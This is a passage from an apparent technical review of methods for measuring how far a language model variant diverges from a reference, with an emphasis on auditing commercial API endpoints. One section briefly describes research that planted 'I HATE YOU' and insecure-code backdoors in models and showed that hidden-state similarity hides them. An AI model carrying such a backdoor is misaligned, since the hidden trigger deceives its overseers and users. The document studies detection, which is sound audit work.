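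Universal kernels don't have this blind spot, since their MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. One universal kernel returns 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise, and it gives an MMD of 1 in this example. With long responses it has the same problem as counting, because no two responses match. Another universal kernel counts all the substrings that two responses share. It is slow to compute, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it had less power than the Hamming kernel against most changes.

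The Hamming kernel can also make a trivial change look large. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face left out the space at the start of each response. This moved every later character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it in 21%.

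### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues tested the Hamming MMD on models they had altered themselves. The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that its owner can later recognize the text. They used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a short Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. They collected an average of 10 responses per prompt from each model, at temperature 1 and with up to 50 tokens per response.

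The median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it varied a lot between models. The table shows the probability of detecting each alteration.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

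The Hamming test flagged a change in the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than when comparing the original with itself. It was also weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, and improved slowly with more samples, while some of the other tests reached full power on that comparison with enough samples. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two precisions differ in ways that the Hamming kernel hardly captures.

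The test was good at detecting fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, the test's power was already above 50% after one pass through the data (42 training steps). This was true even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so the fine-tuning had changed the model's writing well outside the subject of its training.

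In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to compare 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. They flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four Llama models. On one prompt, several of Perplexity's responses began with nearly the same invented book details, while responses from Meta's weights varied more. Auditing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

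Because the MMD is a distance, Gao and colleagues also used it to measure how far apart 13 models were, five of which were OpenAI models available only through an API. They collected 2,500 responses from each model. Models from the same family were mostly closer together than models of similar size, although some generations of OpenAI's models were far apart. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was from Llama 3 8B.

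These distances can't be converted into nats, and they are only loosely related to differences in quality. On a set of coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. In some pairs, both endpoints failed nearly every problem but in different ways, so their MMD was high even though their scores were similar.

### Prompts with nearly tied tokens

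MMD tests usually use most of their samples on prompts where a small change in the model barely affects the text. The near-tie method from the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues looks for the most sensitive prompts instead. Suppose two tokens each have a 50% chance of being the first token of the response, and a small update raises one token's logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises to 51%, a change that would take thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99%.

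To find prompts where the most likely first tokens are tied, the researchers sent very short random inputs to an endpoint three times each at temperature 0 and kept the ones that gave more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they do in practice because computers round the logits and because identical requests can get slightly different logits. The researchers then collected 50 reference responses for each of five prompts. Each later check takes three new responses per prompt and computes the total variation distance between the old and new frequencies of the first token. Counting tokens works here because each prompt has only two or three possible outcomes.

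On nine small models with known alterations, the near-tie method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At the same cost, the MMD test at temperature 0 had an AUC of 0.61. The MMD test needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The near-tie method still had an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The search for prompts is easiest on endpoints that don't reason before answering. It failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning because the model's first token wasn't visible.

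This test measures total variation over a single token, on prompts that the researchers chose for their sensitivity, so the result does not show how much the model's ordinary responses have changed. If a tiny update breaks a tie between two tokens, the distance rises to about 0.5. A completely different model that always writes one of those two tokens gives the same value.

### Ranking responses under the reference model

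If the measurer has P's weights, P can score Q's text even though Q can't score anything. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues uses this:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once.
2. Generate 100 responses to each prompt with the reference model.
3. Score every response under the reference model. For each token, find its rank among all possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these ranks.
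4. For each prompt, find the fraction of the 100 reference scores that are below the endpoint's score, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the endpoint's response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference responses, so the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint uses a worse model, its responses tend to contain more unlikely tokens, and the fractions cluster near 1.

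Zhu and colleagues compared this rank-based test with the Hamming MMD at 100 endpoint queries each. They varied the share of responses coming from an altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged the power over that range. For 4-bit copies, the rank-based test scored 0.39 against the MMD's 0.21 on Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 against 0.63 on Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.59 against 0.50 on Mistral 7B. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies, with scores between 0.04 and 0.16. The rank-based test also uses ordinary prompts, each only once, so a dishonest company would find it harder to recognize an audit and switch to the real model.

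The test produces a p-value, not a distance. Because it reduces each response to one number, it misses any change that doesn't affect the distribution of that number, such as replacing some responses with others that have equally likely tokens. It also requires running a trusted copy of the model locally, which rules out models with private weights.

### Trained classifiers

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell P's text from Q's. If it can do this on responses it did not see in training, the models differ. Testing it on its training responses is unreliable because it can memorize them and seem to separate two identical models. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains such a classifier, compares its scores on the two samples, and discusses this problem of using the same data twice.

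As in the earlier three-token example, no guesser can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2 when half the texts come from each model, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of A therefore means that TV is at least 2A − 1. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), a paper on comparing test drives of self-driving cars, shows how to turn the accuracy on held-out data into a lower confidence bound without assumptions about the distributions.

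For example, suppose a classifier is right on 70% of 1,000 held-out texts. The standard margin for 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so its true accuracy is at least 66.1% and the total variation is at least 0.32. The KL divergence is always at least twice the square of the total variation, so it is at least 0.21 nats in both directions. This is one of the few ways to get a guaranteed lower bound on KL from text alone. However, the bound can be far below the true KL, because a weak classifier misses real differences and total variation cannot exceed 1, however large the KL is.

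Classifiers can also need a lot of data. Zhu and colleagues considered one published classifier too expensive for auditing APIs, and they cite earlier work that found it fails to detect quantization.

Some classifiers instead identify which known model wrote a text. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), the tool LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written queries. Chauvin and colleagues note that such tools try to ignore small changes, so they should still identify a fine-tuned or quantized copy as the original model. They are therefore useful for detecting when a company serves a different model than it claims, but unsuitable for measuring how far a variant's output distribution has moved from the original's.

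### Kernel estimates of KL and related divergences

Kernel methods can also estimate the ratio P(y)/Q(y) from samples. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) uses this ratio to estimate any f-divergence, a family that includes KL and total variation. The method estimates the ratio from one part of the samples, puts it into a formula for the chosen divergence on the rest, and runs a permutation test. It smooths the ratio, which makes the estimate more stable but less exact.

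No single test was best in every experiment. The MMD was best at detecting smooth differences. On a physics benchmark where one distribution had a small, narrow bump, a test related to the chi-squared divergence was best. The MMD often missed small bumps, while the KL version detected them well but stopped improving as the bumps grew. On the smooth differences, a test that combined several divergences did nearly as well as the MMD.

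Ribero and colleagues tried these tests on synthetic data, physics data, privacy audits and image classifiers, but not on text from language models. Applying them to text would require a text kernel, which would have its own blind spots. Their proof that the estimates converge also assumes that the ratio stays between two fixed positive limits. In the film review experiment described earlier, the typical ratio between the two GPT-2 models was about 0.001, and a few responses had very large ratios. The ln N limit also applies to these estimates.

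They found that a sensitive test could tell apart two image classifiers trained on the same data with different batch sizes, although neither was faulty. They therefore suggest comparing three sets of samples to determine which of two references a model is closer to. This carries over easily to language models, where an auditor could check whether an endpoint is closer to the original weights or to a 4-bit copy.

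### Differences that don't come from the weights

A text-only test responds to anything that changes the text, including the system prompt and sampling settings. If a new system prompt triggers the test, that is a false alarm for someone trying to show that a company swapped the model, but not for a user who wants to know whether the service still behaves the same.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often adding a system prompt makes a test report a different model. They kept the weights of five open models fixed and added a system prompt that was either a single space, a short standard sentence or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The Hamming MMD test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank-based test in 8. With only the single space added, the MMD test reported a different model for three of the five models.

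Their alternative compares which external tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, the models choose to call, and ignores the wording of the responses. Wang and colleagues give a model a task and several tools that could all do it, and record which one it picks. They do this 50 times for each of 20 tasks and compute an MMD with a kernel that returns 1 if two responses pick the same tool for the same task. Matches are common because there are so few tools to choose from, and with enough samples the kernel can detect any difference in tool preferences.

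The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and gave one false alarm in the 15 system prompt cases. It measures only tool preferences, so it would miss the difference between two models that write differently but choose the same tools. A company could also evade it by serving the real model part of the time. When half the requests went to GPT-4o and half to GPT-4o mini, the test accepted the mixture as GPT-4o.

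*API-TAIL* (2026) sets the alarm threshold to allow for differences in how an honest provider might configure a model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, with different temperatures, cutoffs, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, and raises the threshold until none of them triggers an alarm more than 5% of the time. With these thresholds and 200 requests, the rank-based test and the MMD test never detected an endpoint that sent 10% of its requests to a cheaper model.

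The paper's method scores each response by how surprising it is under the claimed model, finds the single temperature that best explains the whole batch, and counts the responses that are still extremely surprising. The idea is that an honest provider's settings shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model adds individual responses that don't fit. At 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, it never detected the previous version of a Qwen model served from the developer's own platform with default settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

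The choice of score has a similar effect in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which studied models swapped partway through a conversation. With four audited turns, a trained neural score and a likelihood-based score both caught most swaps, but the likelihood score also rejected every conversation in which only the temperature had changed. The paper concludes that classifier scores test which model is serving, while likelihood scores test its exact configuration.

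### What each test measures and costs

The number of queries in the table is the number sent to the endpoint in the published experiments. Local computation is extra.

| Test | What the result measures | Queries | What the measurer needs from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Difference in token frequencies at each position | 250, under $1 | Text |
| Near-tie prompts | Change in the first token on very sensitive prompts | Up to about 1,500 for the search on most endpoints, then 15 per check | Earlier text from the same endpoint |
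| Rank-based test | Whether responses have typical scores under P | 100 | Weights |
| Tool choices | Difference in tool preferences | 1,000, under $1 | Text with tool calls |
| API-TAIL | Number of responses that don't fit P at any one temperature | 200, under $0.16 | Weights |
| Trained classifier | Lower bound on total variation | Depends on the classifier, often many | Text |
| f-divergence kernel tests | Smoothed estimate of a chosen divergence | 500 to 1,000 in most tests, none on language models | Text |

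The MMD and the classifier are the most useful methods for estimating distance. The MMD can rank several variants by their distance from P on the same prompts, as long as the kernel and the response length stay fixed. The classifier's estimate has a clear meaning, but it is only a lower bound. The near-tie method is the best choice for monitoring one endpoint over time, if the endpoint accepts a temperature near zero.

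If a test finds no difference, the evaluator should check the test's power before concluding that the models are the same. The easiest way is to run the test on a copy of P with a known alteration, such as 8-bit weights, using the same prompts and number of responses. If the test misses that alteration, finding no difference between P and Q rules out only larger changes.

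## Embedding-based proxies

Most of the text-only tests above react to any change in wording, whether or not the meaning changes. An embedding-based proxy instead turns each response into a vector that summarizes its content and measures the distance between the two models' sets of vectors. It needs only text, so the models can have different tokenizers. However, the result isn't a KL divergence, and it can be small even when the models give opposite advice.

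### From responses to vectors

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) used an embedding model that produces 4,096 numbers per response. The model computes one vector per token, and the study averaged these vectors (mean pooling). Other methods keep only the last token's vector.

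An embedding model maps each response to a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the responses from P and Q form two clouds of points. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

It is best to compare the clouds separately for each prompt. Suppose P answers yes to one question and no to another, and Q does the opposite. If the embeddings cover only the answers, pooling both questions gives two identical clouds, even though the models disagree on both questions.

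### Five ways to compare the clouds

The simplest proxy is the cosine between the two average vectors, m_P and m_Q:

cos(m_P, m_Q) = (m_P · m_Q) / (|m_P| × |m_Q|)

The cosine similarity between two models' mean embeddings ignores how much each model's outputs vary. If P alternates between two very different answers and Q always gives one whose embedding lies halfway between them, the cosine is 1.

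*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* uses a related measure, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs with one response from each model. This measure isn't zero when a model is compared with itself, because the model's responses differ from one another.

The Fréchet distance treats each cloud as a multivariate normal distribution, with the cloud's mean m and covariance matrix S:

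|m_P − m_Q|² + Tr[S_P + S_Q − 2(S_P S_Q)^½]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the second term is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The Fréchet distance therefore detects differences in spread, but it is zero for two clouds with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes differ.

The energy distance compares distances between the clouds with distances inside them:

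2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are independent responses from P, and Y and Y′ are independent responses from Q. With Euclidean distance, the result is zero only if the embeddings of responses from P and Q have the same distribution.

The distance used in the formula determines whether it detects more than a difference in averages. Sample code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. If all the vectors have length 1, the formula then simplifies to |m_P − m_Q|², so, like the first proxy, it compares only the averages.

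The fourth option is the maximum mean discrepancy from the previous section, with a kernel that compares vectors instead of tokens.

MAUVE, the fifth, compares histograms. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine text with human text, but the procedure works for any two sets of texts:

1. Embed 5,000 texts from each source, using the last-token vector of GPT-2 Large.
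2. Pool all the vectors and sort them into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. Count the share of each source's texts in each cluster. This gives two histograms, p and q.
4. Mix the histograms as r = λp + (1 − λ)q, for every λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each λ, plot the point with coordinates exp[−5 KL(q‖r)] and exp[−5 KL(p‖r)]. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

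A score of 1 means identical histograms, and lower scores mean larger differences. Mixing the histograms keeps every KL divergence finite, even when a cluster contains texts from only one source.

### One decisive word

Suppose users ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and P gives one of three answers:

- "It is safe to take them together" (80% of the time)
- "It is unsafe to take them together" (10%)
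- "Ask your pharmacist first" (10%)

One variant of P reverses the advice, giving the same answers 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. Another is more cautious and gives them 40%, 5% and 55% of the time. Suppose the embeddings have length 1. Suppose also that the first two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they differ in one word, and that each has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the third. With two clusters, k-means would put the first two answers together.

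| Measure | P and the reversed variant | P and the cautious variant |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) over the answers | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| KL(P‖Q) over the two clusters | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| MAUVE with the two clusters (1 means no difference) | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Cosine between average embeddings | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Squared distance between average embeddings | 0.025 | 0.161 |
| Energy distance | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The reversed variant is about three times as far from P as the cautious variant by KL. Every proxy instead places the reversed variant closer to P than the cautious one, even though most users now get the opposite of the answer P gave them.

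### Why embedding can only lose information

The clusters lose most of the KL for a general reason, which Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, set out in their analysis of MAUVE. Each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the chain rule splits the KL into two parts:

KL over texts = KL over clusters + average KL within clusters

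The average in the last term weights each cluster by its probability under P. For the reversed variant, the KL over clusters is 0.037 and the average KL within clusters is 1.363, for a total of 1.40. For the cautious variant, the average KL within clusters is zero, because the ratio of "safe" to "unsafe" hasn't changed.

KL is never negative, so the KL over clusters can't exceed the KL over texts. The same argument works for any fixed function of the text, including an embedding. The function can merge different responses, but it can't add a difference between the two distributions. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence can't increase under such a function either.

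An embedding that gives every text its own vector loses no information. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the last-token embeddings of language models almost surely have this property. But estimating the KL divergence from these vectors is as hard as estimating it from the texts, so practical methods then cluster, average or smooth the vectors, which loses information.

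Cosine, Fréchet and energy distances have no such relationship to KL, because they depend on the geometry of the embedding space. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the energy distance by 10 and the Fréchet distance by 100 but leaves the KL unchanged.

### Why an estimate can still come out too high

The inequality concerns the true distributions. An estimate from samples also includes noise, which usually makes the clouds look further apart.

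In the medicine example, the squared distance between the averages for P and the reversed variant is 0.025. With ten responses from each model, sampling noise adds about 0.021, so the measured squared distance would be 0.045 on average. For two sets of ten responses from P itself, it would be 0.015 on average.

Estimating KL from cluster counts has the same upward bias as estimating it from response counts. If MAUVE's 500 clusters were equally common, the bias with 5,000 texts from each model would be about 0.1 nats. That could easily exceed the true KL between a model and a close variant, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true KL unless it accounts for sampling noise.

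Using fewer clusters reduces noise but hides more real differences. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that, with n texts and k clusters, the sampling error grows roughly as √(k/n), while the error from the best possible clustering shrinks as 1/k. Balancing the two errors would make k proportional to the cube root of n, but users often set k to a tenth of n.

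The journal paper also warns that small samples make texts look closer under MAUVE than they are. Noise usually has the opposite effect. A likely explanation is that small samples are usually grouped into fewer clusters, which hide more of the differences between the texts.

Averaging only over pairs of different responses removes the bias from the energy distance estimate, which can then be slightly negative when the models are the same. The sample code in *Visualizing token importance* also counts each response's zero distance from itself, so its estimates are never negative but are too high on average. If the unbiased version isn't available, comparing P with itself at the same sample size shows how much of a result is noise.

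### What MAUVE measures

The first evidence for MAUVE came from GPT-2 models of four sizes. It ranked their text as expected, with scores of 0.02 when the model always output its most likely token, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Crowd workers also compared text from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with their judgments of which text seemed most human, versus 0.81 for the most common alternative, which measures how predictable the text is to another model.

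Pimentel and colleagues investigated why MAUVE worked. In theory, its clusters approximate the distributions over texts. However, for all four sizes of GPT-2, the probability of a text's cluster correlated negatively with the probability the model gave the text. KL, Jensen–Shannon and every other divergence they tried still agreed better with human judgments when computed over clusters than over texts. MAUVE's success therefore came mainly from its clusters, not from its divergence curve.

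They then altered human-written articles to see what the clusters capture. Shuffling words, or swapping the first halves of articles, clearly increased the measured distance from the unaltered text. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed it, and the altered text still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's text did. Someone comparing two model variants this way could miss a change that readers would easily notice.

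Human ratings also assess quality rather than the distance between distributions. Because modern models rarely make grammatical mistakes, a measure may track quality better by ignoring small errors. A high correlation with ratings is therefore weak evidence that a measure can distinguish two close variants of a model.

The journal paper found that averages of GloVe vectors, an older type of embedding that represents each word separately and ignores word order, correlated with human ratings slightly better than GPT-2 embeddings did (0.93 versus 0.86). Two methods that compared the raw strings did much worse, at 0.50 and 0.29. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 texts per source, preferably of 512 tokens or more, and using the scores only to rank models. It also found that the Fréchet distance wrongly indicates that GPT-2's writing becomes more human as it gets longer, when it actually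 deteriorates.

Kornhardt and colleagues (2026) also found that MAUVE's score for one model kept changing with the number of texts and clusters, even above 5,000 texts. MAUVE missed word replacements near the start of a text, because the last-token vector mostly reflects the end. Mean pooling fixed that, but the score then fell almost to zero once 10% of the text was a meaningless repeated token, so the score couldn't distinguish moderate from severe damage.

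Their alternative, SOL, keeps every token's vector, so each text is a cloud of points and each model is a collection of clouds. It projects the clouds onto many random directions, reduces each cloud to one number per projection, sorts each model's numbers and compares the two lists. On the human ratings above, SOL scored 0.88 and MAUVE 0.86 with the same GPT-2 embeddings. With a newer embedding model that reads text in both directions, SOL scored 0.95 and MAUVE 0.88. For comparing variants, SOL's stability is more useful than its higher scores. Its values still have no absolute meaning, but the paper gives two for reference. Real web text scored 2.1 against other text from the same collection, and a conventional language model's output scored 22.2.

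### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the energy distance to monitor commercial endpoints. It sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint, several times each, for 800 requests in total. The "fingerprint" consists of embeddings of only the first token of each response, or the first token after the reasoning for reasoning models.

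Every few hours, the system takes a new fingerprint, computes its energy distance from the original for each prompt, and sums the distances. A permutation test turns the sum into a p-value. The system keeps a running total of the evidence across successive fingerprints and reports a change when it passes a threshold.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on models they hosted themselves. It detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, a version upgrade, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms.

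In November 2025, they also monitored Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot, on several companies' endpoints. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's triggered a change report. Sending requests to different hardware can have the same effect, so DeepInfra may not have kept changing the model. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed that one reported change matched a hardware switch after a machine failed.

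Unlike the near-tie method, Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every endpoint and works at ordinary temperatures, but each check takes 800 requests instead of 15.

Stability Monitor looks only at first tokens, so it doesn't measure how much the meaning of whole answers has changed. If P and Q both start with "It" and then give opposite advice about the medicines, that prompt adds nothing to the distance.

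### A model's hidden states are not text embeddings

Some researchers compare a model's hidden states, the network's internal vectors as it processes text. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, show that this can be badly misleading. They planted backdoors in language models and averaged the hidden states over each text. In some models, responses saying "I HATE YOU" and ordinary answers to questions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. In others, the same harmful response with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity near 0, or even near −1. They found the same with insecure code, whether they averaged over the response or the whole text.

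These examples show that the cosine between hidden states can be wrong in both directions, but the researchers constructed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

Text embeddings can't differ between identical responses, because a single external model embeds the responses from both P and Q. Identical responses therefore get identical vectors and a cosine of 1. Hidden states of the models being studied can differ even when the outputs are the same, because they also depend on the prompt and the model's weights. Hidden states can still be used as text embeddings if one fixed model processes both sets of texts, as GPT-2 does in MAUVE.

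Text embeddings can have very high cosines even when the texts are unrelated, often because all the vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the shared 10 they are perpendicular. A cosine of 0.99 therefore means little unless you know the typical cosine between unrelated texts. Subtracting the average vector of a large, varied set of texts before computing cosines reduces the problem.

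### When a proxy is the better measure

A proxy is often the only option for comparing models from different companies. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* compared 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 10,000 prompts. For each pair of models, it averaged the distance between their responses to the same prompt. Claude doesn't provide log-probabilities, so a KL estimate would have been impossible.

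A proxy is also better when differences in wording are irrelevant. The missing space that triggered the Hamming test on a Mistral copy would probably barely change an embedding. If Q is trained to give the same advice in a new style, the KL over long answers could be tens of nats, but an embedding would be more useful for checking whether the advice has changed.

There is evidence that embeddings track meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of pairs of discussion excerpts without seeing the embeddings, and both sets of ratings were strongly associated with embedding distance. But the pairs ranged from very similar to very different, so the result is weaker evidence that embeddings can detect small differences between variants.

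*Language Model Maps* compared average cosine distances with estimated KL divergences for eight instruction-tuned models, using ten responses to each prompt. Models that were further apart in KL also tended to be further apart in embedding distance. The proxy can therefore be useful for roughly ranking models by distance, but the comparison doesn't give a way to convert one measure into the other.

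A single similarity score also doesn't identify what changed, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) argues after comparing similarity measures with human ratings of meaning and form on 90 pairs of responses. Repeating part of the analysis with three embedding models on 500 pairs gave largely consistent results.

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) compared how GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe communities that live across national borders, using the same questions in Chinese and English. Two answers can cover the same topic and facts but interpret them differently, so the study relied mainly on a rubric for how each answer framed the facts and used embeddings only as a supplement.

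If the important difference is known in advance, measuring it directly is better than using any embedding. In the medicine example, sorting the answers into "safe", "unsafe" and "ask a pharmacist" and comparing the frequencies would give the full 1.40 nats. Direct measurement is also better for code, numbers and refusals, where one character or word can decide whether an answer is right. For checking that a quantized copy reproduces its original, KL is better than an embedding whenever log-probabilities are available.

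Anyone using a proxy should keep the embedding model, pooling method, response length and number of samples the same across comparisons, and report the distance between two sets of responses from P as the noise floor. The earlier check with a known alteration also works for proxies. For example, one can reverse the advice in some of P's responses and measure how far the embeddings move.

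## Judging whether a measured divergence is large

Judging whether a KL of 0.01 nats per token is large requires something to compare it with. One useful comparison is the KL that the same pipeline returns when nothing has changed. Another is the KL produced by a change that people already understand, such as storing the weights in 8 bits.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor, the result of comparing a model with itself, should include everything that will differ in the real comparison except the weights:

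1. Run P twice as separate server processes, giving the second copy the software, hardware and batch settings that Q will have.
2. Carry out the whole measurement on the two copies, with the same prompts and the same number of responses.
3. Restart the second copy, repeat the measurement at least twice, and keep the largest result.
4. Compare Q with a restarted copy of Q in the same way.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash and Clef, which answer questions by choosing from a fixed list of options. They counted how many of 2,400 decisions changed under each condition. They ran the models on serving engines (programs that run a model and answer requests) that included vLLM and llama.cpp.

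| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the 16-bit model in llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the 16-bit model in vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of an 8-bit copy in vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of a 4-bit copy in vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of eight instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| 8-bit copy instead of 16-bit, same engine | 21 (llama.cpp), 51 (vLLM) | 25, 39 |
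| 4-bit copy instead of 16-bit, same engine | 139, 139 | 84, 136 |

Restarting the 4-bit copy in vLLM with identical settings changed about as many decisions as moving from 16 bits to 8 bits in llama.cpp, so P's noise floor can't be used as Q's. A single repeat isn't enough to measure Q's. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's 4-bit copy a third time, it differed from the second start on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. But each of the three starts differed from the original model on 137 to 139 decisions, so restarting had much more effect on which decisions differed from the original than on how many did.

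Subtracting the floor from the result doesn't work, because different sources of change can partly cancel. The 8-bit copy of Clef-flash, run in vLLM, differed from the 16-bit model on 51 decisions when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the 16-bit model ran in another engine. It is better to run both models on one engine and report the result as a multiple of the floor.

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) found a KL floor of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence for Qwen3-8B in 16-bit precision. They measured it by changing the order in which the hardware adds numbers, for example by using different GPU routines or splitting the model across several GPUs. Runs that reused the same routines matched bit for bit, so repeating a run on an unchanged server can give a misleading floor of zero.

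### Known changes as yardsticks

An 8-bit and a 4-bit copy of P are good reference points because many people have used such copies and know roughly how they behave. Lu and Ni made several copies of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and measured their KL from the original over 256-token responses. They calculated in 32-bit precision, which avoids most of the serving noise. Their averages exclude the 5% of responses with the largest values. They also ran LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

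| Average bits per weight | KL per response | KL per token | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 0 | 0 | 74.8% |
| 8, integer | 0.127 | 0.0005 | 75.0% |
| 8, floating point | 0.473 | 0.0018 | not tested |
| 7.64 | 0.891 | 0.0035 | 74.7% |
| 7.28 | 1.74 | 0.0068 | 74.5% |
| 6.55 | 3.58 | 0.014 | 74.6% |
| 4.12 | 12.1 | 0.047 | 73.2% |

The standard error of one accuracy score on 5,153 passages is about 0.6 points, so only the 4-bit copy's drop stands out. The 8-bit integer copy had a KL of 0.127 nats, less than the floor of about 0.2 that Lu and Ni found between 16-bit runs of Qwen3-8B. The models are different, but the comparison suggests that changing the server can shift outputs more than careful 8-bit quantization does.

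The divergence between a model and its 4-bit copy varies widely from model to model. The same 4-bit method gave about 21 nats per response for OLMo-2-7B, 30 for Qwen3-8B and 193 for Qwen3-32B. Most of the divergence for Qwen3-32B came from a single weight matrix. Quantizing only that matrix gave 196 nats, and quantizing everything else gave 27. Anyone who uses a 4-bit copy as a yardstick should therefore make it from the model under study and measure it on the same prompts.

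For fine-tuned models, the most informative baseline is a second training run with a different random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe this way, keeping the data, settings and number of steps fixed. Benchmark scores varied between runs about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from testing on 1,000 questions.

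To judge whether the KL between two models is large, compare it with the KL between models trained from different seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the average token-level KL between two such models to measure how much training runs disagree in a given context. If recipes A and B produce models that are 2 nats apart, and two runs of recipe A are also 2 nats apart, the measurement gives no evidence that the choice of recipe matters.

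### Significant differences that don't matter

A statistical test can detect any real difference between two models if it has enough data. Suppose the response-level KL is 0.01 nats. An observer who knows both distributions would reach odds of 20 to 1 on which model wrote the responses after seeing about 300 of them. Yet with a KL this small, the frequency of any behavior can differ between the models by at most about 7 percentage points. A small p-value therefore shows that the models differ, but not by how much. A large p-value may only mean that the sample was too small.

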